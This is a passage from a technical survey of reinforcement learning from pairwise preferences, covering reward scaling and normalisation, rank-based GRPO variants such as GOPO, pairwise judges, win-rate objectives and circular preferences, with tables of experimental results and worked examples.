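if everything else stays fixed. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. A reward model can be perfectly accurate and still have almost no variance, if it gives nearly the same reward to all the likely answers and keeps its large gaps for answers that the policy hardly ever produces. For a simplified type of policy, Razin and colleagues also prove that such a model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets nearly every pair wrong but gives a very high reward to one good answer.

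To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong existing reward model played the part of the true reward and supplied all the comparisons. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of data, from pairs written entirely by the policy being trained to pairs written entirely by other models. They also made a flattened copy of the true reward, which kept the order of all answers but shrank the gaps between them. Four of the seven rewards show the range:

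| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Pairs of the policy's own answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Fitted to other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on a fitted reward worked better than training on the true reward, but with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

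Across the six reward models, excluding the true reward, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of answers, had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six models, and one of them, the flattened reward, was an artificial case that lowers the correlation for accuracy. In a separate test with public reward models, the model with the highest variance was also inaccurate. It produced the largest gains in its own score, but these did not turn into higher true reward.

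Razin and colleagues put all the rewards on the same overall scale before training, so the differences come from how each reward distributes the gaps between answers' scores. This supports the charge in one respect, because it shows that ranking answers correctly is not enough for efficient training. It also shows that a single rescaling won't solve the problem. The same reward can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another, because the policies tend to give different answers.

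Reward size has no such effect when the program does not train on the reward. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the program returns the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, and Razin's group proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

### Putting fitted rewards on a common scale

The simplest remedy is to normalise the rewards. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the fitted rewards to have an average of zero and a constant standard deviation, because the comparisons had left their average level undetermined. They normalised each reward network's outputs separately before averaging them, which also stops a network with unusually large outputs from dominating the average.

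Normalisation picks the reward's shift and scale by convention, so either may be wrong. Where runs differ in length, setting the average reward to zero could still be the wrong shift. The standard deviation also depends on the sampled behaviour, so if the clips are all nearly equally good, dividing by a small standard deviation turns trivial gaps into large ones. Because normalisation scales all gaps equally, it does not correct errors in the reward's shape.

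Discarding the sizes of rewards altogether can also cause problems. Christiano's group clipped the true rewards in Atari games, which left little more than their sign. They considered this unsuitable for the simulated robots, where the relative size of rewards matters for learning. They also tried fitting the reward to true numerical scores instead of comparisons, and for the robots the comparisons worked much better. They think this is because the scores varied so much in scale that they were hard to predict. Comparisons can therefore make the reward easier to fit, even if the policy later depends on the sizes of the fitted rewards.

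A common scale is more important when one policy has to serve many people. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) fits a reward that depends on the user, whom the program identifies from a few of their earlier comparisons. The fitted rewards had vastly different scales for different users, so a policy trained on all of them would learn mostly from the users with the largest rewards.

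Their solution is to replace the reward of a state with its win likelihood, which is the average predicted chance that the user would prefer it to the other states in the data. Suppose the fitted rewards for three states are 0, 1 and 2 for one user and 0, 10 and 20 for another. Counting a state as an even match for itself, the win likelihoods are as follows:

| State | First user's reward | First user's win likelihood | Second user's reward | Second user's win likelihood |
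|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Best | 2 | 0.70 | 20 | 0.83 |

This rescaling reduces the second user's range from ten times as wide as the first user's to about 1.6 times as wide. Poddar and colleagues found that it improved the policy in experiments with simulated users, in simulations of navigating a maze and of placing a box with a robot arm.

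Win likelihoods keep the numbers between 0 and 1, but they depend on which other states are in the data. Adding many poor states raises the win likelihood of every decent one and brings the decent ones' values closer together. Because of the upper limit, a state that beats all the others by 10 also gets almost the same number as one that beats them by 1,000. If the larger gap reflects a real disaster avoided, the policy can no longer account for it.

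### Giving each comparison its own scale

Those remedies rescale rewards after fitting. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, change the fit itself. Each comparison gets its own value of *s*, which the program chooses during training between a lower and an upper limit. The fitted gap for a pair is then

$$r(A) - r(B) = s\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

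where *p* is the share of judges who prefer A. The method selects a large *s* for clear preferences and a small *s* for ambiguous ones. With one of the settings that Hong and colleagues plot, the limits are 0.1 and 5 and the switch comes at a share of about 80%:

| Share preferring A | Gap, usual model | Gap, adaptive scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 8.67 |
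| 95% | 2.94 | 14.72 |

They tested the method in ten runs on each of three simulated robots, using comparisons generated from the true reward. The best policy's return rose by 6% for HalfCheetah, 9% for Ant and 28% for Hopper. The new rewards predicted preferences about as accurately as the old ones, so the improvement probably came from the sizes of the gaps.

Another result for Hopper suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to return. When the researchers tuned the usual method for the best policy, the reward was 92.1% accurate and the return was 1,325. When they tuned it for accuracy instead, accuracy rose to 93.2% but the return fell to 745. Adaptive scaling made such drops in return smaller but did not eliminate them.

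The method also works with DPO. In a summarisation task, adaptive scaling increased the learned gap from 1.13 to 30.4 for a pair with one clear summary and one nonsensical one, and reduced it from 0.385 to 0.031 for a pair of nearly identical summaries. The scales were also larger, on average, for pairs that human judges had marked with higher confidence, which suggests that the scales reflect how strong a preference is.

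However, the program usually sees only one answer per pair, so it cannot know the true share and has to infer the strength of a preference from the fitted rewards themselves. About 60% of the comparisons for Ant and 40% of those for summarisation ended at the scale's upper limit, so doubling that limit would have doubled many of the intended gaps. Hong and colleagues describe a variant without an upper limit, but it still has a setting that controls how fast the scale grows. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that once the scale can differ between pairs, the comparisons alone no longer determine the relative sizes of the gaps, so these also depend on the designer's settings.

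The more recent *ResponseRank* ranks comparisons by how strong the preference is and treats each strength as the difference between two rewards. This helps estimate these differences from limited data. The method needs some evidence about which preferences are stronger, though, and in theory it leaves the same things undetermined as the Bradley-Terry model.

*The Missing Coefficients* separates a judge's noise from the judge's values by requiring the weights on the parts of a reward to add up to 1. If the fitted coefficients are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the noise is 0.25. A more consistent judge with the same priorities might have coefficients of 6 and 2, which give the same weights and half the noise. Bıyık and Sadigh used a similar convention, limiting the length of the weight vector, but it left the judge's consistency mixed in with the weights. Making the weights add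 up to 1 is still a choice of unit, and the method assumes that all of a user's answers have the same noise level.

Choi and colleagues still fit a reward model, but they use it only to rank a group of answers to the same prompt, without trying to correct the sizes of the rewards.

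## Replacing reward magnitudes with ranks and win rates

Choi and colleagues call their rank-based method GOPO (Group Ordinal Policy Optimization). It changes one step of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm for training language models.

### What GRPO already removes

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024, at first for mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. It does without the extra network that PPO trains to estimate a baseline. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of *G* answers, and a checker or reward model scores them. The advantage of answer *i* is its z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its reward is above or below the group's average:

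$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Adding 100 to every reward in a group doesn't change the z-scores, and neither does multiplying them all by ten. GRPO therefore corrects errors of shift and scale, even if they differ from prompt to prompt. If a reward model tripled every gap between rewards for medical questions but not for recipes, the exaggeration would do no harm. GRPO doesn't correct errors in the relative sizes of the gaps within a group, because the z-scores depend on them.

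GOPO keeps only the order. The best answer gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. If ρ is an answer's rank, with 1 for the best, then

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G - 1}$$

The two methods can push the same answer in opposite directions, as in this group of five:

| Reward | GRPO's advantage | GOPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.58 | −2 |
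| 0.1 | −0.53 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.47 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.42 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2 |

The answer with a reward of 0.3 is second best, yet GRPO makes it less likely because the top answer has pulled the average up to 1.12. This is sensible if the top answer is that much better, since it should then get probability that would otherwise go to the runner-up. But if the reward model gave the top answer a 5 by mistake, that one error dominates the GRPO update. Using ranks limits the error's effect, though GOPO still gives the overrated answer the highest advantage because it takes the order from the fitted reward model.

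### GOPO's results

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to chat. Each update used 128 prompts with eight answers per prompt. At regular points in training, GPT-5 compared answers from the GOPO policy with answers from a GRPO policy that had trained for the same number of steps. It judged each pair on five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the majority decided the winner. Averaged over all these checkpoints and three settings for the randomness of the answers, GOPO's win rates were:

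| Model size | Summarising | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 55% | 51% |
| 4 billion | 53% | 53% |
| 8 billion | 57% | 53% |

The individual win rates ranged from 46% to 62%, so the advantage is real but modest. It is clearest for summaries. The gain in speed looks larger. On summarisation, the 8-billion-parameter model needed 100 steps of GOPO to match the fitted reward that GRPO reached after 200, and the smallest model needed 250 instead of 500. GPT-5 preferred the answers from these early GOPO policies to those from the finished GRPO policies 52% of the time.

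### Ranks or larger steps

GOPO's advantages are also larger than GRPO's, which could explain the faster training. The average squared z-score in a group is always 1, while the average squared rank advantage is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

With eight answers this is about 1.7, so the typical advantage is about 1.3 times as large. Choi and colleagues show that the squared noise in the gradient also grows by a factor of about 1.7. If a group's rewards are evenly spaced, GOPO's advantages are exactly GRPO's multiplied by 1.31, and the two methods differ only in step size.

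Some optimisers adapt their own step size and would cancel part of this difference, but not its effect on the KL penalty. Making every advantage 1.31 times as large while keeping β fixed is much like cutting β by about a quarter, which lets the policy move further from the reference. The KL divergence did rise faster under GOPO, and Choi and colleagues attribute this to the larger gradients. But they compared the policies after equal numbers of steps, not at equal distances from the reference, and did not run GOPO with its advantages shrunk to GRPO's size. Their results are good evidence that GOPO works at these settings, but not that ranks are the reason.

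*HumorGen* (2026), a project that trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write jokes, found the opposite. A language model compared all the jokes in groups of 24, and the researchers turned the results into ratings. They trained one model with z-scores of the ratings and another with evenly spaced ranks. In a later tournament between models, the z-score version scored 1,094 and the rank version 955, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The researchers conclude that ranks discard useful information about how much funnier one joke is than another.

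Here, however, the ranks ran from 1 to −1, so their standard deviation was 0.60, compared with 1 for the z-scores. The model was also trained differently, by imitating every joke in a fixed collection with more weight on those with higher advantages, so a narrower spread meant imitating more of the bad ones. In both studies, the version with more widely spread advantages did better, as we would expect if spread matters more than the choice between ranks and z-scores.

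### What happens to near-ties

Neither method accounts for groups whose answers are all about equally good. GRPO gives rewards of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84 the same z-scores as rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, from −1.41 to 1.41. GOPO's advantages run from −2 to 2 in both cases. GOPO also widens near-ties in a group with one outlier. In the earlier example, the two worst answers are 0.05 apart under GRPO and 1 apart under GOPO. Choi and colleagues present this as a strength because it amplifies small but reliable differences, but it is a weakness if the small differences are mostly noise.

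*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains why this may matter. Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true quality of the answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 1, errors make up about 1% of the variance in rewards. If the true standard deviation for another prompt is 0.05, errors make up 80%. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation gives both prompts the same influence on the policy, while only subtracting the average gives the first, more informative prompt about nine times as much influence as the second.

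The researchers tested this by removing the division from GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a Bradley-Terry-style reward, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose from 57.0% to 61.2%, and its creative writing score on another test from 61.1% to 68.1%. The division made little difference in mathematics, where the reward had no noise and depended only on whether the answer was correct.

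This is evidence for keeping some magnitudes. The gaps between fitted rewards may not reliably measure how much better one answer is than another, but when the gaps within a group are tiny, the order probably means little. GOPO cannot use that information because its advantages have the same spread for every prompt.

### Asking the judge for comparisons

A program can also rank the answers in a group without scoring them, by having a judge compare them. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for image generation. The policy generates eight images for a prompt, and a model trained to compare images judges all 28 pairs. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of the other seven images that it beats. GRPO then turns the win rates into z-scores as usual.

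They included a useful control, in which they took the scores from an ordinary reward model and converted them into win rates. This discards the magnitudes without changing the judge. They evaluated the images on UniGenBench, their own test of how well images follow their prompts, and on an existing test called GenEval:

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
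| Scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| The same scores, as win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Converting reward magnitudes to win rates accounts for 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained on UniGenBench and about a quarter of the gain on GenEval. Most of the improvement came from replacing the judge. Wang and colleagues still consider win rates the main reason training became more stable, because the conversion alone greatly reduced a drift towards unnaturally dark images.

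They also say that win rates help by spreading out rewards that would otherwise be bunched together. But GRPO then divides by the spread, so a wider spread can't help by itself. Win rates also don't stop the method from inflating near-ties. If the judge chose at random between eight equally good images, some would win more often by luck, and the division would turn that luck into advantages of the normal size.

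Each comparison produces one win and one loss, so a group's average win rate is always 50%, however good the images become. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that training cannot raise this average, and that the updates need not follow the gradient of any single objective. Developers therefore need a separate measure to see whether the policy is improving.

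Comparing every pair becomes expensive as groups grow. In Wang's experiments, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per update instead of 3 with eight images per group, and 22 instead of 5 with sixteen. The cost matters more for agents that use tools, because the judge has to read two long trajectories for each comparison. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, reduce it with a knockout tournament:

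1. The policy produces one trajectory by always taking its most probable next step, and samples the others at random.
2. A language model compares each sampled trajectory with the first one, which gives a provisional ranking.
3. The trajectories enter a knockout in which the highest-ranked meets the lowest-ranked, and so on.
4. The program ranks them by how far they got and breaks ties by their average scores. It then gives them evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0, and GRPO's formula converts these into advantages.

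A group of 16 needs 30 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. In a travel-planning test with groups of eight, the policy trained this way beat reference answers 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.9% when the judge compared every pair and 30.2% for a double-elimination tournament with random starting positions. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses a similar idea for long-form writing. A language model picks the winners of repeated tournaments, and each round is worth a set number of points. The designer chooses those points and so decides how large the gaps between rewards are, which means the method uses magnitudes again, though they don't come from a fitted reward.

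With groups of 16, ArenaRL had a win rate of 41.8% in travel planning, against 16.4% for GRPO with scores from a language model. On research reports, it had 64.3% against 25.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that scoring fails because good answers all receive similar scores, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and scoring the same answer again changes its score by about as much as good answers differ from each other.

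The comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking, because ArenaRL's judge also read the agent's reasoning and tool use, while GRPO's judge read only the final answers. The language model that judged during training was also one of the two that evaluated the results, though their verdicts agreed with people's 73.9% of the time. On research reports, GRPO's agent produced a valid answer in only 17% of cases, against 99% for ArenaRL, so GRPO's win rate there is based on very few answers.

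Yu isolated the effect of asking for comparisons by giving the same language models the same material in different formats. Two versions of Gemini 3.5 Flash judged written descriptions of a simulated spacecraft's flights, and Yu checked their answers against the true returns:

| Judge | Scoring each flight | Ranking a group | Comparing two flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57% | 64% | 65% |
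| Flash, the stronger model | 55% | 66% | 66% |

These are the shares of pairs ordered correctly, with ties counted as half right. The scores did badly largely because about half the pairs tied. The stronger model gave a 0 or a 9 to nearly half the flights. Some of the remaining errors were arguably not errors, because the simulator gave no landing bonus to craft that stood still on the pad with their engines firing slightly, and the judges' instructions did not mention this. The experiment supports the claim that language models compare better than they score, and suggests that much of the success of Pref-GRPO and ArenaRL comes from better judgements.

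### Comparing what follows each action

All these methods give every action in a trajectory the same advantage. Yu instead compares trajectories at many time steps. Eight trajectories begin in the same state and then develop independently. At a given step, a judge compares every pair of trajectories still running, based on what happens from that step to the end. The advantage of the action taken at that step is its trajectory's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of opponents. If the trajectory beats five of the other seven and loses to two, the action's advantage is 3/7, or 0.43. Yu's method doesn't fit a reward model or use any numerical reward.

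Yu proves that this advantage depends only on rank, so any change to the returns that preserves their order leaves it the same. GRPO's z-scores stay the same only when the returns are shifted or rescaled. Yu's result applies to the total reward from a given step onwards, not to the reward at each step. Suppose one trajectory earns 3 and then 0, while another earns 2 and then 2. The second has the higher total, 4 to 3. Squaring each reward preserves the order of the individual rewards but changes the totals to 9 for the first trajectory and 8 for the second, so the first now ranks higher.

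On average, the update is an ordinary policy gradient that uses a win rate against other trajectories still running in place of the return. Steps that few trajectories reach get less weight, because all the opponents may have ended by then. If only 10% of trajectories last until a certain step, the chance that at least one of seven opponents is still running is 1 − 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 52%, so actions at that step count for about half as much.

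Yu proves that when nothing depends on chance, the best policy is stable, meaning that if a little probability moves to a worse action, the update moves it back. With random outcomes, the update may favour an action that usually wins but has a lower average return.

A win may also reflect a better position rather than a better action. To correct for this, Yu trains a network to predict from the two states alone which trajectory will win, then subtracts the expected result from the actual one. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a trajectory with a predicted 70% chance of winning has an expected result of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. The network learns from the same comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model. Because its prediction does not depend on the action, its errors don't change the average update, as long as it trained only on earlier batches. When a learned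 model supplied the whole advantage, the policy improved quickly at first and then steadily got worse.

### Which mistaken comparisons do harm

Yu shows that different kinds of judging mistakes have different effects. If a judge gives the wrong answer 25% of the time regardless of the pair, the average update shrinks by half, since 75% − 25% = 50%, but the noise does not. If the mistakes are mostly on near-ties, comparisons with a clear winner keep almost their full weight. If the judge favours whichever trajectory comes first, the mistakes average out as long as the presentation order is unrelated to the actions.

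Yu tested this on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with about a quarter of the comparisons wrong in each case. The figures are average returns over ten runs:

| Mistakes | Comparisons alone | With the state network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Any pair, at random | 70 | 259 |
| Mostly near-ties | 258 | 261 |
| Favouring one position | 250 | 263 |

Only random mistakes caused serious harm, which the state network prevented. Pref-GRPO also held up fairly well when Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of its comparisons at random. Its UniGenBench score fell from 69.5 to 67.9.

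A judge that fails only on near-ties still does harm if there are too few clear pairs to learn from. This may happen early in training, and Yu thinks it explains why so few flights landed when a language model was the judge.

### The tests in six environments

For the main experiments, Yu wrote down each test and its decision rule before running it. Comparisons came from the true returns, so the judge never made a mistake. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, every method came close to the maximum score, and in a small grid world with a locked door, the comparison methods reached the goal in all ten runs. The other four environments separated the methods more clearly:

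| Environment | Comparisons alone | With the state network | GRPO with true returns | PPO with a fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 | 2,196 | 1,622 | 2,371 |
| Hopper | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,914 | 1,827 |
| LunarLander | 262 | 258 | 252 | 205 |
| Acrobot | −128 | −86 | −129 | −208 |

In these tests GRPO used the true returns from each step onwards, so it differed from the basic comparison method mainly in using magnitudes. None of the differences between the two was significant, though only the LunarLander results were consistent enough to show that they perform equally well to within 10%. Yu rescaled both sets of advantages to the same overall size, so larger steps can't have hidden a difference. This comparison is the control that the GOPO experiments lack, and it shows no clear benefit or harm from using ranks. It doesn't settle whether ranks help with a fitted reward,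 because true returns contain none of the errors that GOPO is supposed to protect against.

Assigning credit to each step instead of to the whole trajectory changed returns far more than replacing reward magnitudes with comparisons did. After 2 million steps on HalfCheetah, GRPO had an average return of 2 when it gave each trajectory a single advantage, and the method that compared whole trajectories had −39. With a separate advantage for each step, the average returns were 1,123 for GRPO and 1,094 for the comparison method.

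Yu also fitted a reward model to the same comparisons and trained on it with PPO. For the two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the fitted reward matched at least 99% of the comparisons, and training on it worked about as well as the comparison methods. On LunarLander it matched only 70%, and training on it did significantly worse, which Yu had not predicted. A per-step reward apparently could not fit those comparisons well. Yu therefore suggests checking what share of the comparisons a fitted reward matches before training on it, and using the comparisons directly if that share is well below 100%.

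Eight trajectories form 28 pairs, so judging all of them at every step of a HalfCheetah run takes about 10 million comparisons. Judging all pairs at only every tenth step kept 99% of the basic method's return but still required about a million comparisons. With the state network, the same reduction in comparisons lowered the return by nearly a quarter.

PPO with the true reward reached a return of 4,488 on HalfCheetah, three times that of the basic comparison method and twice that of the version with the state network. Most of this gap can't be due to the missing magnitudes, because GRPO had them and reached only 1,622. PPO also trains a network to estimate future returns, which lets it estimate more accurately which actions helped. When PPO trained on the fitted reward, it reached only about half the return, even though that reward put 99% of the comparisons in the right order. PPO had no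 such lead on the other tasks. Its result on Hopper was similar to that of the comparison method, and on LunarLander it did significantly worse after 3 million steps, with a return of 235 against 262.

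## Average reward or chance of winning: which goal comparisons serve

Researchers usually judge these methods by average return, but training only on comparisons optimises for winning as many comparisons as possible. When outcomes depend on chance, these two goals can require different policies.

In Yu's example, a safe action always yields 0, while a gamble yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so an agent that maximises average reward should choose the safe action. But the gamble wins 90% of comparisons, so Yu's update moves the policy towards it.

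Training on the true rewards does not guarantee the safe choice either. Yu also ran GRPO on this problem, and it settled on the gamble in all 20 runs because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two samples, one of each action, the better sample gets a z-score of 1 and the worse −1, whether their rewards differ by 1 or by 20. The gamble's average advantage is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the same as with comparisons. If the program only subtracts the group's average, the gamble gets 0.5 when it wins and −10 when it loses, which averages −0.55. In Yu's runs, only a version without the division chose the safe action.

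### Whether the −20 means anything

If −20 is a sound measure of harm, the comparison method has learned to accept a disaster one time in ten. But the designer may have made the number up, as with the −60 for a patient's death. The gamble has the higher average reward whenever the loss is smaller than 9, so it would have been the better choice if the designer had written −5. The comparisons show only that 1 is better than 0 and that 0 is better than the loss.

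Fitting a reward to the comparisons hardly helps, because gaps this large are almost impossible to measure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would mistakenly prefer a loss of 9 to the safe action about once in 8,100 comparisons, and a loss of 20 about once in 485 million.

The judge would reveal more by comparing ten runs of the gamble with ten runs of the safe action. The gamble then comes out ahead only when all ten runs succeed, which happens 35% of the time. The judge has to know that one loss outweighs nine gains, so the comparison depends on cardinal information, as it does with Zhang and Ying's batches.

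The designer could also choose a different goal. Buffet and colleagues describe several that give bad outcomes more weight than an average does. One is to limit the chance of reaching a set of unacceptable states. Another is to compare policies by their outcome at a chosen quantile, such as the boundary of the worst 5% of runs. At that quantile, the gamble gives the loss and the safe action gives 0, so the safe action is better whatever the size of the loss. This comparison needs only an order over outcomes and a choice of quantile, so a designer with only ordinal information does not have to count wins.

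The two goals can differ even without a rare disaster, and even when judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three answers whose rewards are 0, 0.69 and 2.20. Under either goal, an unrestricted policy should always give the best answer. But suppose the policy can give the best answer only if it gives the worst one twice as often, a restriction that a strong KL penalty can approximate. Mixing the best and worst answers this way gives an average reward of 0.73, slightly above the middle answer's 0.69, but the middle answer beats the mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons.

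### Preferences that run in a circle

In these examples a reward exists, and the only question is whether to maximise its average. Circular preferences are a more basic problem because no reward fits them. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, describe a robot that people judge on its position, speed and stability. Suppose three of its motions have these scores, where 3 is best:

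| Motion | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A judge who prefers whichever motion is better on two of the three features will prefer A to B for position and speed, B to C for position and stability, and C to A for speed and stability.

The same table produces a circle if the columns are three people instead of three features. Each person has a consistent ranking, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox in voting theory.

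A reward for these motions would need *r*(A) > *r*(B), *r*(B) > *r*(C) and *r*(C) > *r*(A), which no three numbers can satisfy. Replacing the Bradley-Terry curve doesn't help, because the same contradiction arises in any model where the option with the higher reward is more likely to win. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) also prove the converse, that some reward puts every pair in the right order if no preferences are tied or circular.

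To check whether any circle exists, it is enough to look for circles of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

The circle of policies in the example from Busa-Fekete's group is a weaker objection to using rewards. The judge ranked all nine trajectories consistently, so a reward could represent every judgement. The circle came from counting wins between policies, and it would disappear if the program compared their average rewards.

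A program can still fit a Bradley-Terry reward to circular preferences, but the result is not very useful. If each majority is two thirds and each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three options the same reward and predicts a 50% chance for every pair. A slight imbalance breaks the tie. In an example by Munos and colleagues, three groups of people have circular preferences overall, and the answer with the highest reward changes depending on whether the first group is slightly smaller or slightly larger than the other two. A policy that maximises the reward without a KL penalty would switch completely from one answer to the other.

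### A mixed policy that no other policy beats

One solution is to let the policy choose at random, with well-chosen probabilities. Munos's group and Swamy and colleagues (2024) both look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The minimum is the policy's win rate against its strongest opponent, and the maximum is attained by the policy with the highest such win rate. That policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a game where two policies each try to produce the preferred answer. Because the game is the same for both players, the best win rate either can guarantee is 50%.

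Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. The policy gives these answers with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. Subtracting 50% from each win rate gives the margins, and the policy's average margin against each opponent should be zero:

1. Against an opponent that always answers A, answering B has a margin of −0.1 and answering C has one of 0.2. So −0.1*b* + 0.2*c* = 0, and *b* = 2*c*.
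2. Against an opponent that always answers B, the equation is 0.1*a* − 0.3*c* = 0, so *a* = 3*c*.
3. The probabilities must add up to 1, so *a* = 1/2, *b* = 1/3 and *c* = 1/6.
4. Against an opponent that always answers C, the average margin is −0.2 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0, as it should be.

If each pair were equally common, a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the same preferences would rank B highest, because B wins 60% of its comparisons and the others each win 45%. But a policy that always answers B loses 60% of the time to one that always answers A. If the three majorities were equal, the mixed policy would give each answer a third of the time.

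Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that an unbeaten mixture exists even when there are infinitely many policies. The proof requires that small changes in an action or in the policy's parameters have only small effects, and that the parameters stay within a bounded region that includes its boundary. Their mixed policy draws one setting of the parameters at the start of a run and keeps it until the end. Their evolutionary search does not look for this mixture, though. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the later methods to 2015 work by Dudík and colleagues, who called the solution a von Neumann winner.

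Munos and colleagues apply the idea to language models:

1. The program trains a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers and predicts the chance that a person would prefer the first.
2. The current policy writes one answer and an opponent policy writes another.
3. The predicted chance of winning serves as the reward in an ordinary policy update, with a KL penalty.

A policy that trains only against its latest version may cycle between answers. When it mostly answers A, C does best against it. Once it has moved to C, B does best, and then A again. Munos and colleagues instead train the policy against either a blend of the current policy and the initial one, or an approximate average of past policies. For the blend, they prove that training converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty, if the policy can store a separate probability for every answer.

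The equilibrium policy can give the same answer every time. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, it mixes answers only if no single answer beats all the others. In one of their examples, the policy always gives one answer, although only 53%, 52% and 51% of judges prefer it to the three alternatives. The policy doesn't randomise to avoid the rare loss in Yu's example either. The gamble beats the only other action 90% of the time, so the policy always gambles.

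### Markov decision contests

Whole runs are difficult to compare when they are very long or have no fixed end. Colaço Carr and colleagues define the Markov decision contest, a problem in which the comparisons are between single moments, each a state together with the action taken in it. In place of a reward, the contest has a preference margin, a number for each pair of moments that is positive if the first is better and changes sign if they swap places. A policy is optimal if its average margin against every other policy is at least zero, with the moments drawn from each policy's long-run behaviour.

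The margin also determines which goal the policy is optimised for. If the margin is always 1 or −1, the goal is to maximise the chance of winning. If it is the difference between two rewards, the goal is to maximise average reward. In Yu's example, the gamble wins by 0.8 on average under the first margin and loses by 1.1 under the second. A method can therefore allow for circular preferences and still account for the size of a loss, if someone can supply the sizes.

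Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy needs no memory of earlier states. The average margin depends only on how often each moment occurs, and a policy that looks only at the current state can produce the same frequencies as any policy with memory. Such a policy may have to choose actions at random, which is never necessary when maximising average reward. The proof assumes that under any fixed, non-random policy the agent eventually settles into a single recurring set of states.

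A computer can also find an optimal policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Colaço Carr and colleagues do this by working with the frequencies of the moments, which gives a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. With 100 states and four actions in each, the program has 501 variables and 901 constraints. The more obvious method, which treats every non-random policy as a possible move in the game, would have to handle 4<sup>100</sup> policies, or about 10<sup>60</sup>.

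Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI) is intended for larger problems. In each round, the program scores every moment by its average margin against the policy's recent behaviour, then makes actions that lead to high scores more likely. In its exact form, HPI returns a policy that reproduces the average behaviour over all rounds. The bound on this policy's distance from the optimum halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

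They tested HPI and a variant, HPI-Clip, against the self-play method of Swamy's group on 13 simulated control tasks, with runs of up to 2,048 steps. Eleven were standard tasks, in which the margin was the difference in the usual reward. The other two had circular preferences. In one, a robot arm's position is better if it is further anticlockwise, so the best policy keeps going round. In the other, a walking robot's height beats speed, speed beats stability, and stability beats height, so the best policy spends a third of its time on each. The table counts the tasks on which each method learned significantly faster or slower than self-play, over ten training runs:

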